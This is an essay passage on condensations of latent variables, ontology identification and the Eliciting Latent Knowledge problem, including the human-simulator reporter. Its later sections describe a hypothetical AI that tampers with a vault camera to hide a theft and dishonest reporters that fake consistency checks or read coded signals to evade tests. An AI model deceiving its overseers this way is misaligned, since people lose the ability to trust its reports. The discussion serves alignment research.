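Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. The observables are the questions visitors may ask, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged for at least one of them. A good set of notebooks keeps the pile small for every combination of questions.

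In condensation, typical questions need only a small part of the information, according to *Condensation and Relevance* (2026). Ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, but the clerk may have to decode all of it to answer one question.

Each latent contributes to a set of observables, and we must be able to rebuild each observable from the latents that contribute to it. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives the example of a text about animals. Storing only the topic "animals" isn't allowed, because a reader couldn't tell whether a word was "cat" or "dog".

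For a set of observables A, the conditioned score adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to anything in A. We calculate each entropy given the broader latents, which are those that contribute to all the same observables and at least one more. The broader latents are already included in the sum, so conditioning on them avoids counting the information they contain again in the narrower ones.

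The score can't be lower than H(A), the entropy of the observables. If it equals H(A) for every choice of A, the latents form a perfect condensation.

For the blood counts and scans, we can use infection as a latent that contributes to both, and keep the blood count and scan as latents that each contribute only to themselves. The score for the blood count is the entropy of infection plus the entropy of the blood count given infection. Since the blood count determines infection, this equals the entropy of the blood count. The scan's score likewise equals its entropy, and the pair's score equals their joint entropy because the two are independent given infection, so the condensation is perfect.

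The same arrangement is far from perfect for fever and cough. The score for fever is 0.97 + 0.61 = 1.58 bits, while the entropy of fever is only 0.94 bits. The excess of 0.63 bits (after rounding) equals the uncertainty about infection that remains once we know about the fever. To answer a question about fever, a clerk has to fetch a notebook on infection that contains far more than the answer requires.

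### Three models of the same points

A clustering example shows how the score distinguishes models that make the same predictions. Suppose we observe 36 points on a plane that come from four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and those in the same group lie fairly close together. All four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

One model generates the 36 points in order, each depending on all the earlier ones. Its score is perfect for the first point but very poor for the last, because describing the last point requires the latents for all the others. Another model feeds one large random vector into a neural network that generates all the points at once. Its score is perfect for the full set, but answering a question about any single point requires the whole vector.

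A third model uses a latent for the shared shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and some noise for each point. To describe one point, we need only the shape, the centres of its group and cluster, and its own noise. This model scores much better for most sets of points. The score isn't perfect, because a single point doesn't reveal its cluster's exact centre.

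Refinement and containment depend only on the information in the latents and the independences among them. The score can rank one model above others with the same predictions. It also gives a reason to expect that two agents who both organise their knowledge efficiently will arrive at similar latents.

### How closely two condensations match

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. Every latent must be a function of each single observable it contributes to. The latents must also satisfy the independences of a Bayesian network whose arrows run from broader latents to narrower ones.

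Suppose a doctor and a program both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Then any latent in the doctor's model, together with all the broader latents above it, determines the program's latents with the same tags, and vice versa.

We have to include the broader latents because two agents can describe the same narrow concept differently. One might record the centre of a cluster as its position on the plane, while another records its offset from the centre of its group. Neither determines the other, but we can convert between them once we know the group's centre. An analyst who compared these latents one at a time would conclude that neither refines the other, even though the agents have the same concepts.

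A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where information about a concept may leak into neighbouring latents. Recovering a concept in one model may then require a somewhat larger collection of latents from the other. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty based on how well the latents can be inferred from the observables and how far the latents depart from the independences of a perfect condensation.

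Natural latents are a special case of condensations. To build a condensation from a natural latent, we let the natural latent contribute to every observable, keep each observable as its own latent, and leave everything else empty. This construction at most doubles the error. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other then follows from the theorem about condensations.

Conversely, for any group of observables in a good condensation, we can collect all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The observables are nearly independent given this collection, and we can nearly recover it from the observables even if we leave out any one of them. This is weaker than redundancy, which requires each observable to be sufficient alone. We get full redundancy if everything the observables share is in latents that contribute to all of them. For the 36 points, this works for a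 single cluster, but not for a set of points from both clusters, because points in the same cluster also share latents that don't contribute to the rest of the set.

Many distributions have no good condensation. For example, two fair coin flips and whether they match are three observables with no perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, any latent that contributed to two of these observables would be a function of each of them. But any two of them are independent, so such a latent would be constant. The remaining latents would each contribute to only one observable, which would make all three observables independent, but any two determine the third. Demski notes that for some data even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

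Demski is also concerned that the theory accounts for the resources needed to fetch information but not for those needed to compute with it. The theory also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the main argument for these assumptions is that they lead to good theorems. If the theory doesn't describe the pressures on real programs to store information, we have less reason to expect their latents to match ours.

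### One concept for several

Requiring a single observable to reveal every latent above it is very strict. Eisenstat has since proposed a looser condition, "almost perfect condensation", in which a certain number of observables together reveal a latent. For example, suppose each die in a collection has its own unknown bias, and each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. We can learn little about either die's bias from one sum, but we can work it out from many sums that involve that die.

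If the latents in both models contribute to clearly different sets of observables, each latent in one model should correspond to a single latent in the other. This fails when concepts are of similar size. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might represent the tree's position and another the shape of a large branch. If the branch covers much of the tree, information about the tree's position is hard to separate from information about the branch's shape. Eisenstat describes these results informally, and as of 2026 they have no standard published version.

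Eisenstat uses a random walk to show what can happen without one-to-one partners. A walker repeatedly steps left or right at random, and the observables are the walker's positions. One way to model the walk is to choose a time near the middle and use the position at that time as a latent. Given this position, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones. We then choose a time within each half, and so on, until we have a tree of positions.

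Any choice of times gives exactly the right independences, so two agents can choose different times and both have a reasonable model. Suppose the doctor's tree starts with the position after 500 steps, while the program's tree includes the positions after 490 and 510 steps but not after 500. Without any information, the doctor's latent has about 5.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the position after 490 steps reduces this to 2.7 bits, and also knowing the position after 510 reduces it to 2.2. If the program has latents for times closer to 500, knowing those reduces it further.

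So a few latents in the program's model together nearly determine the doctor's concept, though no single latent is that concept. In general, we need a few latents from the second tree to recover one from the first, and they are at the same level or not far below. How much uncertainty remains depends on how far down we go.

The four information verdicts from the previous section still apply, but we have to apply them to groups of latents. Comparing the two trees one latent at a time would show almost no refinement in either direction. If we compared them as wholes, we would call them equal because both determine the entire walk, even though they divide it up differently. A more informative verdict would list, for each of the doctor's concepts, the smallest group of the program's latents that determines it to within a stated tolerance. Nobody has yet made such a list for a person and an AI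 system.

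## What a finished comparison settles about ontology identification

Suppose an analyst has both lists of independences, has allowed for errors, and has found variables in the program that could translate each of the person's concepts. Often several translations will fit. To find what "diamond" refers to in the program's model, the analyst has to choose one, and an obvious rule is to choose the one that preserves the most structure.

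### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early version of this rule. An agent has a utility function over the states of its old model, then adopts a better model with different states. Each new state gets the utility of the old state that a map φ assigns to it. If φ divides a new state between several old ones, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities.

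De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. Both models have finitely many hidden states and the same actions and sensor readings. A program searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. A translated state should also give the same sensor readings as the original. The program adds up the mismatches in both directions and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

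In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

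De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A more serious problem is that it treats look-alike states as the same. Suppose the new model also has a side room where a painted wall makes the sensor read "right end". Only one old state gives that reading, so the sensor part of the score is best when φ maps the side room to the right end. The agent would value standing in front of the painting as much as being at the real right end. The action part of the score could count against this mapping if moving around in the room differed from moving around in the corridor, but a good enough fake would remove that difference too.

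### Structures that fit in more than one way

Ignoring labels also produces ties. If there were two identical corridors and the agent wanted to be in the first, a map that swapped them would score the same as one that didn't.

Lists of independences have the same problem. In a collider, the only independence is between the two causes, so we can swap them without changing the list. If n variables are all independent of one another, we can match them with another agent's n independent variables in n! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for ten variables. In each of the 22 models over three variables, we can swap at least one pair of variables. Larger models are often less symmetric. The counts imply that at least 62% of the semigraphoids over four variables have no symmetry. But a model with many interchangeable parts, such as the beds on a ward, will still have some symmetry.

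*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proves a similar result for similarity ratings. Suppose we know how similar each pair of colours looks to a person and to a program, but not which of the program's colours correspond to which of the person's. We can look for the pairing that makes the two sets of ratings match best. If a relabelling of the colours leaves the person's ratings unchanged, it also leaves the fit unchanged, however much data we collect. For example, with nine equally spaced hues, we can rotate the colour wheel so that red is paired with green, and the fit is just as good.

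Near-symmetries matter too, but some are harmless. In a set of 93 colours, swapping two neighbouring shades hardly changes the ratings or the meaning of either name. The paper therefore considers only relabellings that move at least half of the colours a long way, and looks for the one that changes the ratings least. An analyst comparing ontologies could likewise check whether any relabelling that nearly preserves the list would change what most of the concepts mean.

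Structure alone can sometimes identify the names. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used similarity ratings, without labels, to match colours between people with typical colour vision and recent GPT models. The same method could not match simple mathematical models of colour to people, even though the models' similarity scores correlated reasonably well with people's. Similarity ratings, however, contain much more detail than a list of independences.

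A list of independences doesn't show whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so a wrong translation can be dangerous. Suppose half of all patients take each of two drugs, and taking one is independent of taking the other. Patients who take neither have a 50% chance of recovery. One drug raises that chance by 20 percentage points, the other lowers it by 20, and together they cancel out. The drugs are the two causes in a collider, and both have the same amount of mutual information with recovery, 0.03 bits. An analyst who matched only the structure could therefore translate "the drug that helps" as the one that harms, and comparing the amounts of dependence wouldn't reveal the mistake.

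### Two reporters that look equally honest

An AI may also know that appearances are misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a robber take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. The predictor must represent the trick somehow, since it predicts the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to report facts such as the theft.

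The simplest approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers in cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayesian network, and describe two reporters that would give the same answers in training:

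- The direct translator works out each of the person's variables from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks those points for a diamond.
- The human simulator takes only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The two disagree only when a person would be wrong. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies them.

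### Preserved independences favour the wrong report

We can use a simplified version of the vault to see which reporter an independence test would choose. This example and its figures are invented. The person thinks that the plan affects the diamond, and that the diamond determines what the camera shows, apart from rare faults. In this chain, plan ⟂ camera | diamond. The AI knows that some plans also tamper with the camera. Here is what happens in 1,000 cases:

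| Plans | Diamond still there | Of these, camera shows a diamond | Diamond gone | Of these, camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (800) | 600 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| Tampering (200) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

When the diamond is gone, the camera still shows a diamond after every tampering plan, but never after an ordinary plan. The person's independence therefore fails for the true diamond, because the image depends on the plan even when we know the diamond is gone. But if a reporter just copies the camera image, the independence holds trivially, because the report determines the image.

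Suppose the person can tell the two kinds of plan apart and knows how often each keeps the diamond safe, but thinks the camera is wrong 1% of the time whatever the plan. A human simulator that gives the person's best guess will then always agree with the camera. A human simulator could instead sample its answers from the person's probabilities.

| Report | Dependence between plan and camera, given the report |
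|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is really there | 0.34 bits |
| The person's best guess, which copies the camera | 0 bits |
| A random answer using the person's probabilities | 0.03 bits |

If we reward reporters for preserving the person's independences, the honest one comes last.

We could also require the report to preserve the person's dependences. Because the person thinks the camera is slightly unreliable, the plan should still give information about the diamond once the image is known. A report that copies the image breaks this rule. But this dependence is only about 0.005 bits in the person's model, below our tolerance of 0.02, so the analyst probably couldn't detect the difference.

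The failed independence works better as a warning. If the analyst already has a correct report on the diamond, the 0.34 bits show that plans affect the camera in some way that bypasses the diamond. Examining the cases responsible would reveal the 150 thefts that the camera hid. But a failure doesn't show that the report is correct, because a report on the weather would also leave the plan and the camera dependent. The analyst needs some other reason to trust the translation before drawing conclusions from a conflict.

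Christiano and colleagues describe a related test that favours the direct translator when the person already has a variable for tampering. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some plans have a feature that the person notices but considers unimportant. For these plans, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, and treats the two as independent. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time.

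The simulator's only evidence is that the diamond looks safe, so it divides these cases between the two explanations, giving each a probability of about 25%. If the explanations were independent, we would expect both together in 6% of cases, but the simulator reports both in only 0.5% because either one is enough to explain the image. This effect is called explaining away, and an analyst could penalise reporters that show it here.

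However, a dishonest reporter could start with the simulator's answers, work out which correlations will look suspicious, and change some answers to cancel them. This requires information about where the person's model is wrong, but a model only somewhat better than the person's might provide enough. Christiano and colleagues say that this objection is far from conclusive, and that some consistency test might still make honesty the easiest strategy.

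### What narrows the choice

Agreeing on some variables in advance removes many symmetries. One agreed cause is enough for a collider, and two agreed colours are enough for the nine hues, because agreeing on only one still allows a mirror image. For n independent variables, we need to agree on n − 1 of them. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) shows how much this can help in practice. Researchers could map pictures to words accurately using correct pairs, but every method they tried without pairs failed unless it started close enough to the right mapping.

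But agreeing on observables doesn't rule out the human simulator. As *Prizes for ELK proposals* points out, the simulator translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else with the person's own reasoning. To rule it out, at least some of the agreed variables have to be facts that the camera can get wrong.

Interventions can settle the direction of an effect. An analyst can learn which of the two drugs is the helpful one by giving patients one of them and watching how many recover. For the vault, one proposal was to change the predictor's internal state just enough to change the reporter's answer, rerun the rest of the prediction, and check whether the other answers still make sense. If we change "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", the predictor should also expect the owner to find an empty pedestal. If the reporter just reports what the camera shows, the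 smallest change that alters its answer might affect only the image.

The Alignment Research Center gave this proposal a prize in its contest for such ideas but also found a counterexample. In the counterexample, described in *ELK prize results*, a dishonest reporter checks one part of the predictor for signs of interference. When it finds some, it treats them as a coded message about which question the analyst is asking, and simulates what a person would say about that imagined situation. The center also describes a counterexample to each of the main types among the contest's 197 proposals.

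Requiring the concept to be a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, would help if the vault had several sensors. Suppose it also has scales under the pedestal and a guard who can touch the diamond. The diamond's presence can be worked out from either the scales or the guard's report, but the faked image can't, so the test would favour the real diamond. But if the AI tampered with every sensor in the same way, the fake would be the natural latent of the sensor readings. The test therefore needs at least two sources of evidence that the AI can't tamper with.

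Checking the answer directly is the most convincing test when possible. In the example, a copy of the camera image is wrong after 75% of tampering plans. If the analyst opened the vault after five randomly chosen tampering plans, the chance that the copy would be right every time would be about 0.1%. The analyst would have to include plans that fool the camera, because the two reporters agree on ordinary plans.

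Christiano and colleagues consider having one person design tricks that fool another, so that the first knows the right answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates the second person, but not one that imitates a more careful person who thinks of every trick that people could invent. Such a reporter could still be wrong about tricks that depend on physics nobody understands, which is where we would most need its help.

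### Whether human and AI concepts converge

The choice would be easier if people and AI systems learned much the same concepts. Christiano and colleagues consider training the simplest reporter that answers correctly. A human simulator has to contain the person's whole model, while a direct translator only needs a rule for finding each concept. They object that these rules could become extremely long if the AI's model is very different from ours.

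Some studies find close similarities between human and AI concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models trained only on text develop concepts that predict people's judgments and match patterns of brain activity. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2024) examines how models judge objects. According to Xinhua (2025), the researchers extracted 66 dimensions from the models' choices, and these correlated strongly with activity in the brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models trained on images as well as text made choices more like people's.

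Other studies find that the similarity is limited to broad categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' groupings agreed with people's much better than chance. But most models' correlation with people's judgments of how typical each item is, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a bat, was below 0.2. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared about 4,400 words and found that models trained on language alone miss the parts of concepts that come from the senses and movement. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also finds that models match people on some dimensions of meaning but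 not others.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) provide the strongest evidence against convergence in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 models, including leading ones from early 2026, what comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social situations and word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while separate groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. The models relied more on word associations and mentioned feelings less than people did. Larger models matched people no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

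When the researchers instead asked models to rate words directly on scales such as emotion, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. The models seem to have these dimensions but use them differently when nobody asks about them. An analyst who asks an AI directly about independences could therefore get an ontology that looks more human than the one the AI normally uses.

Comparisons between AI systems provide indirect evidence on this. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as neural networks grow, they converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. If that were true, people might have converged on the same model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models and language models agree about which ten items are most similar to a given one. Their agreement fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items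 to 0.8% with 15 million. With few items to choose from, both kinds of model match a car with other cars. With millions, the image model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

Much of the similarity between networks may come from their shared design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. Untrained networks scored 0.86, and trained ones scored 0.61. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence so far fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

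I think broad categories such as "bird" probably have fairly simple translations, and "diamond" may well have one too. Finer distinctions seem much less likely to have them. None of these studies measured conditional independences, so we can't use them to determine whether people and models agree about what depends on what.

Convergence would also make the wrong translation, the human simulator, easier to find. An AI that predicts people well already has a model of what they believe, and Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse it. The human simulator would then be simple too, so choosing the simplest reporter might not favour the honest one.

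### Concepts that depend on values

Some concepts may have no natural counterpart in an AI's model because they depend on what people care about. A weed, for example, is a plant that a gardener doesn't want. Two gardeners can agree about every plant's roots, leaves and rate of growth and still disagree about which ones are weeds. A program could predict the garden perfectly without grouping the plants this way, and evidence about the plants alone wouldn't reveal the grouping.

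Even concepts that seem factual can depend on values in unusual cases. Suppose an operation could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it could not digest ordinary food. Most people would not call this dog healthy. If we did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. Whether the transformation matters depends on what we want from dogs and from diamonds.

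Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leaving borderline cases aside. But the right translation of a concept like "weed" has to include the gardener's preferences. A reporter that predicts what the gardener would say after a good look at the plant would be roughly correct, but the same kind of reporter would be wrong about the diamond when the vault's camera shows a misleading picture.
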